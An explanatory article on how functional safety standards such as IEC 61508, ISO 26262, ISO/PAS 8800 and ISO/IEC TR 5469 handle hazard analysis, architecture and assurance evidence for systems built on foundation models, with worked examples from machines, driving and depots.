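# Safety standards for systems built on foundation models: hazard analysis, architectural documentation and assurance evidence

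## How safety standards work and what a foundation model changes

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how the makers of a product find the ways it could hurt someone, design against them, and show an assessor that the result is safe enough. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines all have such standards. The general standard for electronic controls is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Machinery, process plants and nuclear power have their own versions, according to an overview of the standard (IEC, 2022). The methods in these documents suit systems whose parts an engineer can list, such as a sensor, a controller, a valve or a program written line by line. Manufacturers now also build foundation models into such products. These are large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It is far from settled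 how far the existing methods apply to them, or what a standard could reasonably require where those methods don't apply.

### From a hazard to an assessed part

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Its risk combines the severity and likelihood of that harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes writers on AI for often using the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters in safety engineering because engineers use the hazard to determine what a protective function must do and the risk to determine how dependable it must be.

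*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) uses a paper-cutting guillotine to illustrate the whole procedure in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. An operator places a stack of paper under the knife by hand, a clamping bar comes down to hold the stack, and the knife cuts. The analysis identifies three mechanical hazards: the bar can break bones, the moving knife can cut off a limb, and the stationary knife can cut a hand.

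The engineers first try to remove the danger through the machine's design. They cannot weaken the knife, because it would no longer cut, or keep the operator out of the danger zone, because the operator has to line up the paper there. But they can link the knife to the bar so that the raised knife is covered behind it. This protects the operator from the resting knife with a piece of metal and no electronics.

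The control system must handle the other two hazards, and Hauke and colleagues give it six safety functions. One keeps the operator's hands outside the danger zone during the stroke, and another uses a light curtain to stop the cut if somebody else reaches in. Each function's grade depends on how bad the injury would be, how often a person is exposed, and whether they can get out of the way. Here the injury is irreversible, exposure occurs more than once every 15 minutes, and the person can hardly get out of the way, so the grade is "e", the highest of five performance levels. Performance levels are the machine builder's form of integrity levels. Level e requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one expected failure in 1,100 years of continuous running.

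Next, the requirement is divided among the parts. A safety function depends on a sensor, logic and an actuator, and the designer adds up their failure probabilities. If the light curtain accounts for 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the hourly limit and the controller for 4 × 10⁻⁸, the hydraulic valves must stay under 3 × 10⁻⁸. (These three figures are invented.) Finally, IEC 61508 calls for a functional safety assessment by people competent and independent enough to judge whether the work met the standard's aims, according to Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through*.

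The guillotine's emergency stop is a backup. ISO 13850 (International Organization for Standardization, 2015) specifies that a single human action must start an emergency stop and that the stop complements other protective measures, so by definition it needs no performance level of its own. Hauke and colleagues still give the guillotine's stop a two-channel circuit that reaches performance level e, because people use it when a guard has failed.

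IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). SIL 1 means reducing the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten. IEC gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The valve is rated SIL 2, with a risk reduction factor of 150. If the vessel were likely to rupture once in 10 years without the valve, the valve would reduce that to once in 1,500 years.

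A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a safety function, not to a device, so "is this neural network SIL 2?" is a badly formed question. One has to ask which safety function the network is part of and which other components help perform it.

### Random and systematic failure

People often use "error", "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, and standards do not fully agree on their definitions. Khlaaf follows a common set of definitions, in which an error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces a wrong result, a fault is the form the error takes in the software, and a failure is the loss of a required function or of the ability to perform it within specified limits. For example, a programmer of the guillotine makes an error by misjudging when the light curtain's signal arrives. The resulting fault is that the code reads the signal too late in the stroke, which can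 cause no harm for years. The failure occurs when a second person reaches in at that point in the stroke and the knife keeps moving.

A relay that wears out fails at random. Nobody knows when a given relay will fail, but a large batch has a measurable failure rate, and the calculations in the previous section depend on such rates. The late-reading code, by contrast, fails every time the same circumstances recur. Engineers call this kind of failure systematic, and the category also includes failures caused by wrong specifications, omitted safety functions, electromagnetic interference and botched maintenance.

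Systematic failures are probably the larger problem. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and on machinery. It traced the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, and changes made after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small (44% is about 15 incidents), so the exact shares mean little, but in about two thirds of the incidents the primary cause was already present when the system went into service.

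A mistake in a specification has no failure rate, and the profession mostly doesn't claim one. "You don't quantify the performance of code," a practitioner named Burwood says in Operations Engineer; assessors instead audit how people wrote it. For software, a high integrity level therefore means a stricter development process, with more review, testing and documentation. A trained network is like other software in this respect. Its weights do not wear out, and if it misreads a scene today, it will misread the identical scene tomorrow unless its output is deliberately randomized.

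### When nothing has broken

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking detects a pedestrian with its camera but does not brake because a solder joint in the brake controller has cracked. ISO 26262 is the standard that covers functional safety in cars.

Now suppose the hardware has no faults and the code runs as intended, but heavy snow makes the pedestrian hard to see against the road. The software does not recognise her, and the car again does not brake. The cause is a limit of the function itself, which engineers classify under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj et al., 2025), a paper by five NVIDIA engineers, describes ISO 21448 as extending the older standards to performance limits and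 unexpected scenarios.

A system that does what its makers intended can still be dangerous. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for an automated car. Under the system requirement, the car must get into the right lane before a turn. Under the safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the system requirement and still run a motorcyclist off the road.

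Most mistakes of a trained network look like SOTIF problems, since the chips compute exactly what training produced. But the border is less firm than the two examples suggest. Whether the missed pedestrian counts as a malfunction or a limit depends on whether anyone specified what the network had to recognise and in what weather, as someone usually does for a hand-written program.

### Which documents can require anything

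Not everything that ISO and IEC publish is a standard in the strict sense. Their joint drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021), define a requirement as an objectively verifiable criterion from which nobody may deviate who wants to claim conformity. Its verb is "shall". A recommendation uses "should" and leaves other choices open. Text that sets out such provisions is normative, and text that only helps the reader understand or use the document is informative. The drafting rules and ISO's own guide to its publications distinguish these kinds:

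| Document | When it appears | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | After consensus and formal approval | Yes |
| Technical Specification (TS) | While the subject is still developing, or support for a full standard is lacking | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | To meet an urgent market need; lasts at most six years | Yes |
| Technical Report (TR) | To pass on data, such as surveys or the state of the art | No, and no recommendations either |

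The abbreviation in a document's title thus indicates its status. Every AI-specific document that Pitale and colleagues reviewed in 2025, published or in draft, was a TS, a PAS or a TR rather than a full International Standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI and functional safety across industries, is a Technical Report, so manufacturers can neither conform to it nor violate it. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 carries more weight, and a list of new projects from ISO (2026) includes a proposed second part titled "General requirements".

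Even a full International Standard is binding only through a law or contract that refers to it. For example, a builder who follows ISO 13850 for an emergency stop is presumed to conform to the EU Machinery Directive.

The hardest part of the definition to satisfy when writing requirements for AI is "objectively verifiable". An assessor can time a valve that shall open within 2 seconds, but she has nothing to measure when the requirement is that a model shall be sufficiently transparent.

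### Foundation models, end-to-end models and latent representations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training on examples. Until recently, engineers trained each network for one job, such as spotting pedestrians, on a dataset collected for that job. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with foundation models, which developers train on massive, mixed data and then adapt to many tasks through further training or instructions in the input. Examples include large language models, which handle text, and vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

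An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data directly to a planned action. Automated cars traditionally use a series of separate modules instead. Perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will move, planning picks a path, and control turns the wheel. Engineers can inspect what passes between these modules, which helps with safety analysis, but the interfaces are complicated to manage and an early mistake spreads to later modules. End-to-end training removes the interfaces and most of the inspection points with them. Hybrid designs aim for the benefits of both approaches by keeping recognisable modules inside a network that developers train as a whole.

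Whether a driving system is end-to-end doesn't depend on whether it uses a foundation model. A small network trained only on driving can be end-to-end, while a system that uses a language model only to label road signs for a conventional planner is not.

Such a network converts its input into a latent representation, a numerical code whose parts usually have no assigned meaning, before producing an output. GAIA-2, a driving model with an 8.4-billion-parameter core that generates video of traffic scenes, first compresses its camera images 32-fold in space and 8-fold in time. Any information it retains about a cyclist is spread across many numbers and mixed with information about the road and the weather, so an analyst who inspects the code will not find an entry labelled "cyclist".

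Foundation models have begun to appear in physical products. NVIDIA's sales page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* advertises a safety system for robotaxi developers that includes Alpamayo, an AI driving model, paired with "independent safety checks". The page does not explain how the checks work or how independent they are. It also advertises development processes certified by the inspection company TÜV SÜD, which fits the custom of judging software by how people made it. In robotics, Lu and colleagues mention GR00T-N1, another NVIDIA model, as an example of current efforts to use foundation models in operating physical systems. The extent of their use in such systems varies. When Pitale and colleagues surveyed automated driving in 2025, the control layer still relied mostly on older kinds of AI model, for speed and stability.

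### Three mismatches, and how new they are

Much of safety analysis relies on two classical methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table to work upward from the ways each part can fail to the effects of those failures. Fault tree analysis (FTA) uses a logic diagram to work downward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes behind it. Pitale and colleagues argue that both methods are fundamentally limited in three ways when applied to foundation models. They work for a company that sells both these models and the safety systems around them, so they know the subject closely but also have an interest in the diagnosis. How much each claim matters depends partly on whether ordinary software already had the same problem.

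**Discrete states and continuous representations.** In an FMEA, a part either works or fails in one of a few listed ways, such as a valve sticking open or sticking shut. A network computes with continuous numbers, and Pitale and colleagues describe its "failure" as a statistical deviation rather than a switch from one state to another. Engineers already set limits on continuous quantities. The specification turns pressure into pass or fail by naming 2.6 bar and 2 seconds, and the accepted definition of failure includes performance outside specified limits. The new difficulty is that nobody knows what limit to set for a latent number with no assigned meaning. Limits still work at the network's output, where a planned path either demands more grip than the tyres have or does not, so the mismatch is much weaker there than inside the model.

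**Traceable and opaque causes.** FMEA and FTA need chains of cause and effect, and Pitale and colleagues write that no clear chains exist where millions of parameters interact. Causes could already be hard to trace in ordinary software. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time, producing a bug that can look random. Once an engineer finds the bug, however, she can identify the lines responsible and change them. This fits the ISO 26262 definition of a systematic software failure, which has a certain cause that can be removed only by changing the design or something similar. In a neural network, she can replay every multiplication and still find no line responsible for a mistake, so she retrains the network and tests whether the mistake is gone.

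This is the most novel of the three problems, but Pitale and colleagues overstate it. They later draw fault trees through the blocks of an end-to-end model and name causes such as outdated training data. Causes can evidently be traced to particular blocks and datasets, but not to anything smaller.

Classical analysis assumes that a system behaves the same way over time, but a foundation model's behaviour changes with the sequence of inputs and with its surroundings. This is the oldest of the three complaints. An ILO Encyclopaedia article written when IEC 61508 was still a proposal lists systematic faults that appear only under particular combinations of inputs or environmental conditions. The guillotine's behaviour also depends on context. In three of its operating modes, the operator can press a pedal to lower only the clamping bar, which shows where the cut will fall, while shifting the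 paper by hand in the danger zone. The control system therefore has to limit the bar's force during that movement, but not when the bar clamps the stack for a cut.

What has changed is the number of contexts. The guillotine has four operating modes, and an engineer can analyse each. A car's cameras meet an endless variety of scenes, and no one can list in advance which differences between them will matter to the network. A designer can narrow the variety by fixing an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate safely, but even "dry motorway in daylight" contains more than anyone can write down. (A supplier who updates the model also changes its behaviour, but that is a change of product and not of context.)

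Khlaaf is more critical of FMEA and FTA than Pitale and colleagues are. She argues that both techniques come from hardware, where parts fail at random and at known rates, and that they were already poor at uncovering the design mistakes behind software failures. For AI, she recommends starting with methods that examine the whole system. Pitale and colleagues keep both techniques and add failure modes particular to AI. The disagreement is partly about what an FMEA is for. If its purpose is to calculate how often something will fail, Khlaaf's objection is hard to answer, because nobody has a failure rate for errors such as hallucinating a pedestrian. But an FMEA can also be a disciplined way to make engineers ask, part by part, what could go wrong and who would notice, which requires identifiable parts but no failure rates.

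## What present standards and drafts ask for

Most engineers of industrial controls and cars work from IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, neither of which contains rules for foundation models. Committees have since published several documents on AI and are drafting more. These documents cover, in some form, hazard analysis, the choice or description of architecture, and assurance evidence. They treat each topic in varying depth, and some impose no requirements.

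### What carries over from IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 follows much the same sequence as the guillotine example, starting with a hazard and risk analysis and then allocating safety functions to parts of the system. Part 2 sets requirements for the hardware and Part 3 for the software. *AI at work* (2021) describes how the general machinery standard ISO 12100 refers to IEC 61508 on software.

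ISO 26262 takes the same approach for cars. Its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) identifies hazardous events and gives each an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Engineers set a safety goal for each event, and the goal and every requirement derived from it inherit the event's ASIL. Part 6, on software, lists development methods and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither for a given ASIL, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017).

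The most detailed assessment of how far the software techniques of IEC 61508-3 still work for a neural network is in an annex to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the Technical Report known as TR 5469. The annex goes through the techniques one at a time. It separates the elements that do not depend on the application, such as the C++ libraries that run a network, from those that do, above all the trained model. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

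Nearly every technique works for the libraries. Black-box testing, probabilistic testing and fault trees also work for the model, but coding standards are very difficult to apply to it, and formal proof works only for portions of the system.

Test coverage is an example of a technique that developers can still apply to a neural network but that no longer serves its purpose. IEC 61508-3 lists 100% coverage of statements and branches because tests that never execute a branch of a hand-written program can miss a fault there. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road executes nearly every statement without testing whether the network can detect pedestrians.

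Tracing requirements is also a problem, though not for every network. IEC 61508-3 calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement down to the software. TR 5469 gives the example of a goal to detect all pedestrians on the road, for which it is hard to define every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. But existing standards for protective sensors on machines break "detect a person" into smaller functions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace these functions whatever technology does the detecting. The difficulty therefore comes as much from the breadth of the task as from the use of a network.

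So neither base standard covers the trained model. Some International Standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, and the committee behind IEC 61508-3 is reviewing that standard's one entry on AI, which concerns fault correction. The IET, the British engineers' institution, describes the same gap in its 2024 guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, and expects makers to close it with "alternative safety arguments". It adds that there is no general agreement on what good practice for AI would be.

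### The automotive documents

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is a full International Standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes it as applying in addition to ISO 26262 where a system has complex sensors, such as cameras, lidar or radar. The carmaker has to look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, such as snow that hides a pedestrian, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers machine learning in Annex D, which is informative rather than binding, so it doesn't require the carmaker to examine the inside of a neural network in any particular way.

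Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare standards by whether they cover five weaknesses of neural networks: generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. According to their table, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover generalization, which is how well a network copes with scenes unlike its training data. A tick in the table means only that a document discusses a weakness, and the document may not require any action on it. The table also dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022 instead of 2024.

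ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's most demanding AI document. It has a clause on conformity, and its main clauses set general requirements and list work products, the documents a developer has to produce. It is used together with older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that engineers first derive safety requirements for the vehicle system under ISO 26262, then allocate some of them to the AI system and refine them there. What they learn about the AI system can lead them to change the concept for the whole vehicle.

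The safety argument comes early in this process. Developers begin by constructing it and defining the AI safety requirements, and only then turn to data and model development, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They draw the requirements from:

- what the AI system has to do;
- the safety requirements allocated to it;
- the definition of its input space, meaning the range of inputs it should handle;
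- the properties that matter for safety, such as robustness;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- weaknesses discovered in operation.

In the missed-pedestrian example, "brake for pedestrians" might become two requirements that an assessor can check: a limit on how often the network may miss a person at a given distance in falling snow, and a matching requirement for the dataset.

PAS 8800 has a clause of about sixteen pages on data and one of about six pages on safety analysis of the AI system. The data clause covers a dataset from its requirements to its maintenance, including a safety analysis of the dataset itself. The document also covers evidence after release, in clauses on field data, retraining and renewed approval.

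The guidance only partly fits foundation models. Its detailed part on deriving requirements concerns supervised machine learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. Developers typically pretrain a foundation model on huge quantities of data without such labels and may use supervised training only to adapt it. The guidance therefore suits adaptation better than pretraining, where much of the model's behaviour originates.

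ISO/TS 5083, a Technical Specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. It addresses the driving system as a whole rather than the AI inside it, so it complements PAS 8800.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 applies to every industry that uses functional safety. Because it is a Technical Report, it could not include "shall" or "should". It instead uses wording such as a measure "is considered" or "is used", which can sound like an instruction but isn't one. The Indian edition is labelled "Indian Standard" on its cover, but its text is the same and contains no requirements.

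Its best-known part is a scheme that sorts AI in two ways, first by how a system uses the AI. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the paper-cutting guillotine.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make its decisions automatically | A network sees a hand and stops the knife |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; makes no such decisions | A network reports that the light curtain is getting dirty |
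| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the knife |
| B2 | Used only in development; no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for that code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the cuts, which changes how often people reach under the knife |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on a separate computer counts sheets for the invoice |

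The second way to classify a technology is by how well existing safety methods fit it. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods.

One product usually contains components from several classes. The libraries a neural network runs on are Class I, while the committee considers deep learning models "more likely" to be Class II or Class III. A simple linear formula with constants an engineer chose by hand is Class I, even if someone markets it as AI.

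A table in TR 5469 combines the classes with the usage levels. For Class I, the existing concepts for reducing risk apply at every usage level. For Class II, engineers supplement them with measures from the report's later chapters. For Class III at levels A1 to C, the table records that no adequate set of properties and methods was known at publication. At level D, however, the existing concepts apply whatever the class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

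The supplementary measures for Class II link the data to the hazard analysis. For example, if the HARA for a car identifies a pedestrian in falling snow, the developers check whether the datasets contain such scenes, and then whether the test data cover reasonable variations, such as children, wheelchairs and dusk. They also check whether the test data are large and diverse enough to cover all possible states of the trained system, and whether the results stay stable under changes a person would consider irrelevant, such as a different coat.

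On architecture, TR 5469 describes a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within limits, and redundant models whose outputs are combined by voting. It has little on documenting the model itself. Its short passage on documentation lists the learning process and the training, validation and test data as the issues specific to AI, but not the structure of the network. Yet the next passage explains that engineers build a fault model by going through the system's elements one by one and asking how each could fail, so they need a description of those elements. TR 5469 thus presupposes an architectural description without specifying what it should contain.

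### Which class is an end-to-end driving model?

When an end-to-end model drives a car on public roads from camera images, the compiled code and the chips that run it can be Class I, but the trained model cannot. This is because its developers selected training data instead of writing down what the model should do in each situation, which TR 5469 treats as the absence of a specification.

The choice between Class II and Class III is harder because it depends on whether additional methods can give the model the properties it needs, and developers choose those properties case by case. A carmaker that requires only a low measured rate of dangerous paths within one well-mapped district could argue for Class II, since simulation, scenario tests and statistical evaluation exist.

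An assessor who wants a separately testable measure against every hazard in the HARA would put the same model in Class III. Retraining it with snow scenes to fix the missed pedestrians may also change how the car behaves at roundabouts. TR 5469 lists this among the problems of verification, because engineers can't keep protective measures from interfering with one another when those measures are training data, as they usually do in conventional software. The check for complete coverage is also not feasible on public roads.

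Class III is therefore the more defensible label for a model that drives alone on public roads, and Class II becomes more plausible as the maker narrows the operational design domain. But this is a judgement on which competent assessors could disagree, and TR 5469 has no test that would settle it.

The Class III entry records the state of knowledge in January 2024 and does not ban the design. Because of this classification, the carmaker can't cite TR 5469 to support its design, so it has to change the design or find another argument.

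The carmaker could lower the usage level by adding an independent emergency brake and treating that brake as the safety function. The driving model would then move from Level A1 to Level C at best, because its driving still determines how often the brake has to act. As an invented example, if the model heads for a collision once in 200 hours and the brake misses one such case in 1,000, the car collides about once in 200,000 hours. If an update makes the model head for a collision once in 20 hours, the car collides about once in 20,000 hours, although the brake is unchanged.

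Level C does not solve the problem, because the table lists no known methods for Class III there either. Only Level D would, and the carmaker would then need a guard that keeps the car safe whatever path the model outputs. The guard has to locate the pedestrian, so it may well need its own neural network, and someone would have to determine that network's class. That may be easier, because detecting an obstacle is a narrower task than deciding how to drive.

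The carmaker could also make the model easier to analyse. TR 5469 describes splitting a network into modules as a practical aid to tracing and verification, though this gives up part of the simplicity that end-to-end training was supposed to bring. A model whose behaviour people could explain completely would count as Class I, but nobody can explain a large driving model that fully.

Statistics offer a third route, but TR 5469 is not entirely consistent about it. Its section on statistical evaluation includes Class III among the technologies that error statistics can help justify, although its table lists no adequate methods for that class. The statistics give a confidence interval for the error rate rather than a hard upper limit, and they do so only if the test data resemble what the car will meet on the road.

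According to the IET, British practice allows a maker to argue for safety from first principles where no recognised standard fits. The IET recommends precaution if the harm could be severe and the uncertainty is real. A Class III system could still reach the market this way, but the maker would have to build the whole argument itself.

### A hydrogen forecast at Level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If gas leaks into a closed space, a set of small neural networks estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings. A statistical model then forecasts where the gas will build up and estimates the uncertainty of that forecast. Operators in a control room see the results and can act on them. A conventional controller,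 independent of the AI, closes the valves automatically when the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air.

Flehmig and colleagues assign their AI to Level D because of that independent shutdown, but Level C seems to fit the definitions in TR 5469 better. The forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid the shutdown, so a good forecast reduces how often the shutdown is needed. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of Level C.

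The choice matters in practice because Level D, as Flehmig and colleagues note, allows a model to be updated while in use, which can help in complex environments. At Level C, the learning has to finish beforehand. Their design may well be sound, since the shutdown protects the ship under either label, though they tested the forecasts on data from an experimental channel, not a ship. But if specialists can interpret the levels this generously for a fairly simple system, a carmaker with a strong commercial reason to reach Level D can be expected to do the same.

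Flehmig and colleagues also complain that TR 5469 leaves gaps without recommendations. This is partly because it is a technical report, which is purely informative. Its successor will be a technical specification, which can set requirements.

### Drafts on the way

The successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. The committee first planned to put requirements and guidance in a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It closed that project on 6 May 2024 and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* the same day, for the requirements alone. Part 2 will contain the guidance and Part 3 examples of application. The split should make it easier for makers to see which sentences they have to follow.

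Part 1 will set requirements for risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Makers are to use Part 1 with the functional safety standard for their field, so it supplements IEC 61508 rather than replacing it. The joint working group brings together the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI and the IEC subcommittee on functional safety.

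No one can claim conformity with any of this yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

TS 22440 covers large pretrained models only by default. In the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, Part 2 covers all types of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise, and is to include specific details on machine learning. BSI gives Part 3 the same scope. Neither scope statement mentions foundation models. An assessor will therefore be able to apply TS 22440 to a vision-language model in a robot, but will have no assurance that it was written with such a model in mind.

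In aviation, the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing a joint standard for aeronautical products that use AI, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They opened the draft for consultation in August 2025 and were then aiming to publish in June 2026. They set that target before the consultation ended, so it doesn't show that the standard is in force.

The most ambitious plan for large models comes from China. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster CRI, describes an ISO project on the safety of AI in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are taking part. The project is meant to address the poor interpretability and inherent uncertainty of large AI models. The plan is to analyse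 how such models fail at each stage of their life and to turn the results into requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware safety and dataset development. It also includes several levels of diagnosis and redundancy.

If the committee carries this out, it will go further than PAS 8800 by starting from the failures of large models in particular. So far there is only a partisan announcement. The approval that 王 reports came from China's standards administration, and the report gives no project number for matching the work to an entry in ISO's catalogue, such as the proposed second part of PAS 8800. It also describes existing international standards for automotive AI as general principles, which understates what PAS 8800 provides.

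Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours. That limit would be a thousand times looser than the guillotine's if both counted the same kind of failure. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. They can do this for the guillotine because its sensor, controller and valves have separate failure rates. An end-to-end model has no such subsystems, so before anyone can divide the allowance, the committee will have to decide either what it applies to or what structure a model must have.

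### The documents side by side

"Requires" in this table refers to what a claim of conformity demands, not to the law.

| Document | Status | Hazard analysis | Architecture | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | International Standard; requires | Hazard and risk analysis for the whole system | Safety functions allocated to parts; design techniques by SIL | Tests, reviews and independent assessment; many software techniques do not fit a trained model |
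| ISO 26262 | International Standard; requires | HARA, with an ASIL for each hazardous event | Requirements allocated to vehicle parts and software | Methods graded by ASIL; nothing specific to neural networks |
| ISO 21448:2022 | International Standard; requires, but its annex on machine learning only advises | Limits of the function and the conditions that trigger them | Changes to the function or its conditions of use | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
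| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Publicly Available Specification; requires | Safety analysis of the AI system and of its datasets | Choice of architectural measures, with examples | Safety argument, data records, tests and field monitoring |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Technical Specification; can require | For the driving system as a whole | For the driving system as a whole | Verification and validation of the driving system |
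| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical Report; informs only | HARA linked to data; failure analysis of the training process | Backup, supervisor or redundancy; no content set for a model description | Data checks, simulation, physical tests and statistics; no adequate methods for Class III above Level D |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | Draft; Part 1 will require | Used with the functional safety standard for the field | Requirements planned | Requirements on methods and processes planned |
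| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft at the August 2025 consultation | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| China–US project on automotive AI | Announced in September 2026 | Failure analysis of large models over their whole life | Requirements planned on system, model and hardware | Numerical indicators, tests and monitoring planned |

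## Finding hazards at the level of the whole system

Hazard analysis under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 starts with the whole machine or vehicle, even when engineers are most worried about a neural network inside it. The network only produces numbers, which can lead to injury once they reach a motor, a brake or a drug pump, and the severity depends on conditions outside the network. For example, a driving model's failure to detect a pedestrian is harmless while the car is parked but can be fatal at 50 km/h.

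A model that performs well can still contribute to an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants before the doctors suspect it, and identified wrong diagnosis as one hazard. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy, but a doctor could still misread an imperfect alert or trust it too much, so finding the hazard requires analysing the model and the doctor together. Ordinary code around the model can also create hazards. In Khlaaf's example, a calculation error sets a car's speed limit to an invalid number, and the car accelerates uncontrollably.

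### Eight ways to hit a pedestrian

Carmakers find hazards at the level of the whole system with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that ISO 26262 calls for. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies a HARA to a prototype that moves driverless delivery vans around a depot for washing, charging and loading. Sensors throughout the depot track vans and people. A central server predicts where they will move and sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has a radar and camera for emergency braking, and workers can press stop buttons.

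Pandey and colleagues applied four guide words to the functions: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For example, "loss" applied to the brakes means the van cannot stop, and "intermittent" applied to the radio link means a path arrives late. They listed eight hazardous events: these two, loss of the van's obstacle detection, unintended acceleration, a dead radio link, loss of the depot's sensors, a faulty prediction by the server, and an emergency stop that doesn't work. All eight end in a collision with a pedestrian, so they are eight causes of one event. A fuller analysis would probably include collisions with the human-driven service vehicles that share the depot.

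The next step is to grade each event, much as for the guillotine, by severity, exposure and controllability (how well people can still avoid the harm). A lookup table turns the three into an ASIL from A up to D, or into QM, "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Pandey and colleagues derived six safety goals and graded them for three situations:

| Safety goal | Below 10 mph, pedestrians restricted | 10–25 mph, pedestrians restricted | 10–25 mph, pedestrians unrestricted |
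|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes survive a single failure | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay limited | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

They recommend starting at low speed with restricted access, where five of the six goals need only ordinary quality control (QM). Judging by their grades, restricting access seems to matter more than limiting speed. Driving faster with access still restricted raises two goals from QM to A, while letting pedestrians in raises all six. But they did not grade slow driving with unrestricted access, so it is unclear how much a low speed achieves by itself.

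Pandey and colleagues did not need to know how the server makes its predictions, because a wrong prediction leads to the same collision whether it comes from a hand-written formula or a foundation model. Severity depends on the van's speed, and exposure on how often people walk there. A model's opacity therefore doesn't excuse its maker from having a HARA. The model's internals matter later, when the maker has to show that the server meets its grade.

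The four guide words need a fifth, and "plausible but wrong" would be a sensible choice. A foundation model can send a path that is complete, on time and plausible but still wrong, which none of the four describes well. Pandey and colleagues listed faulty prediction anyway, but a less careful team could miss it.

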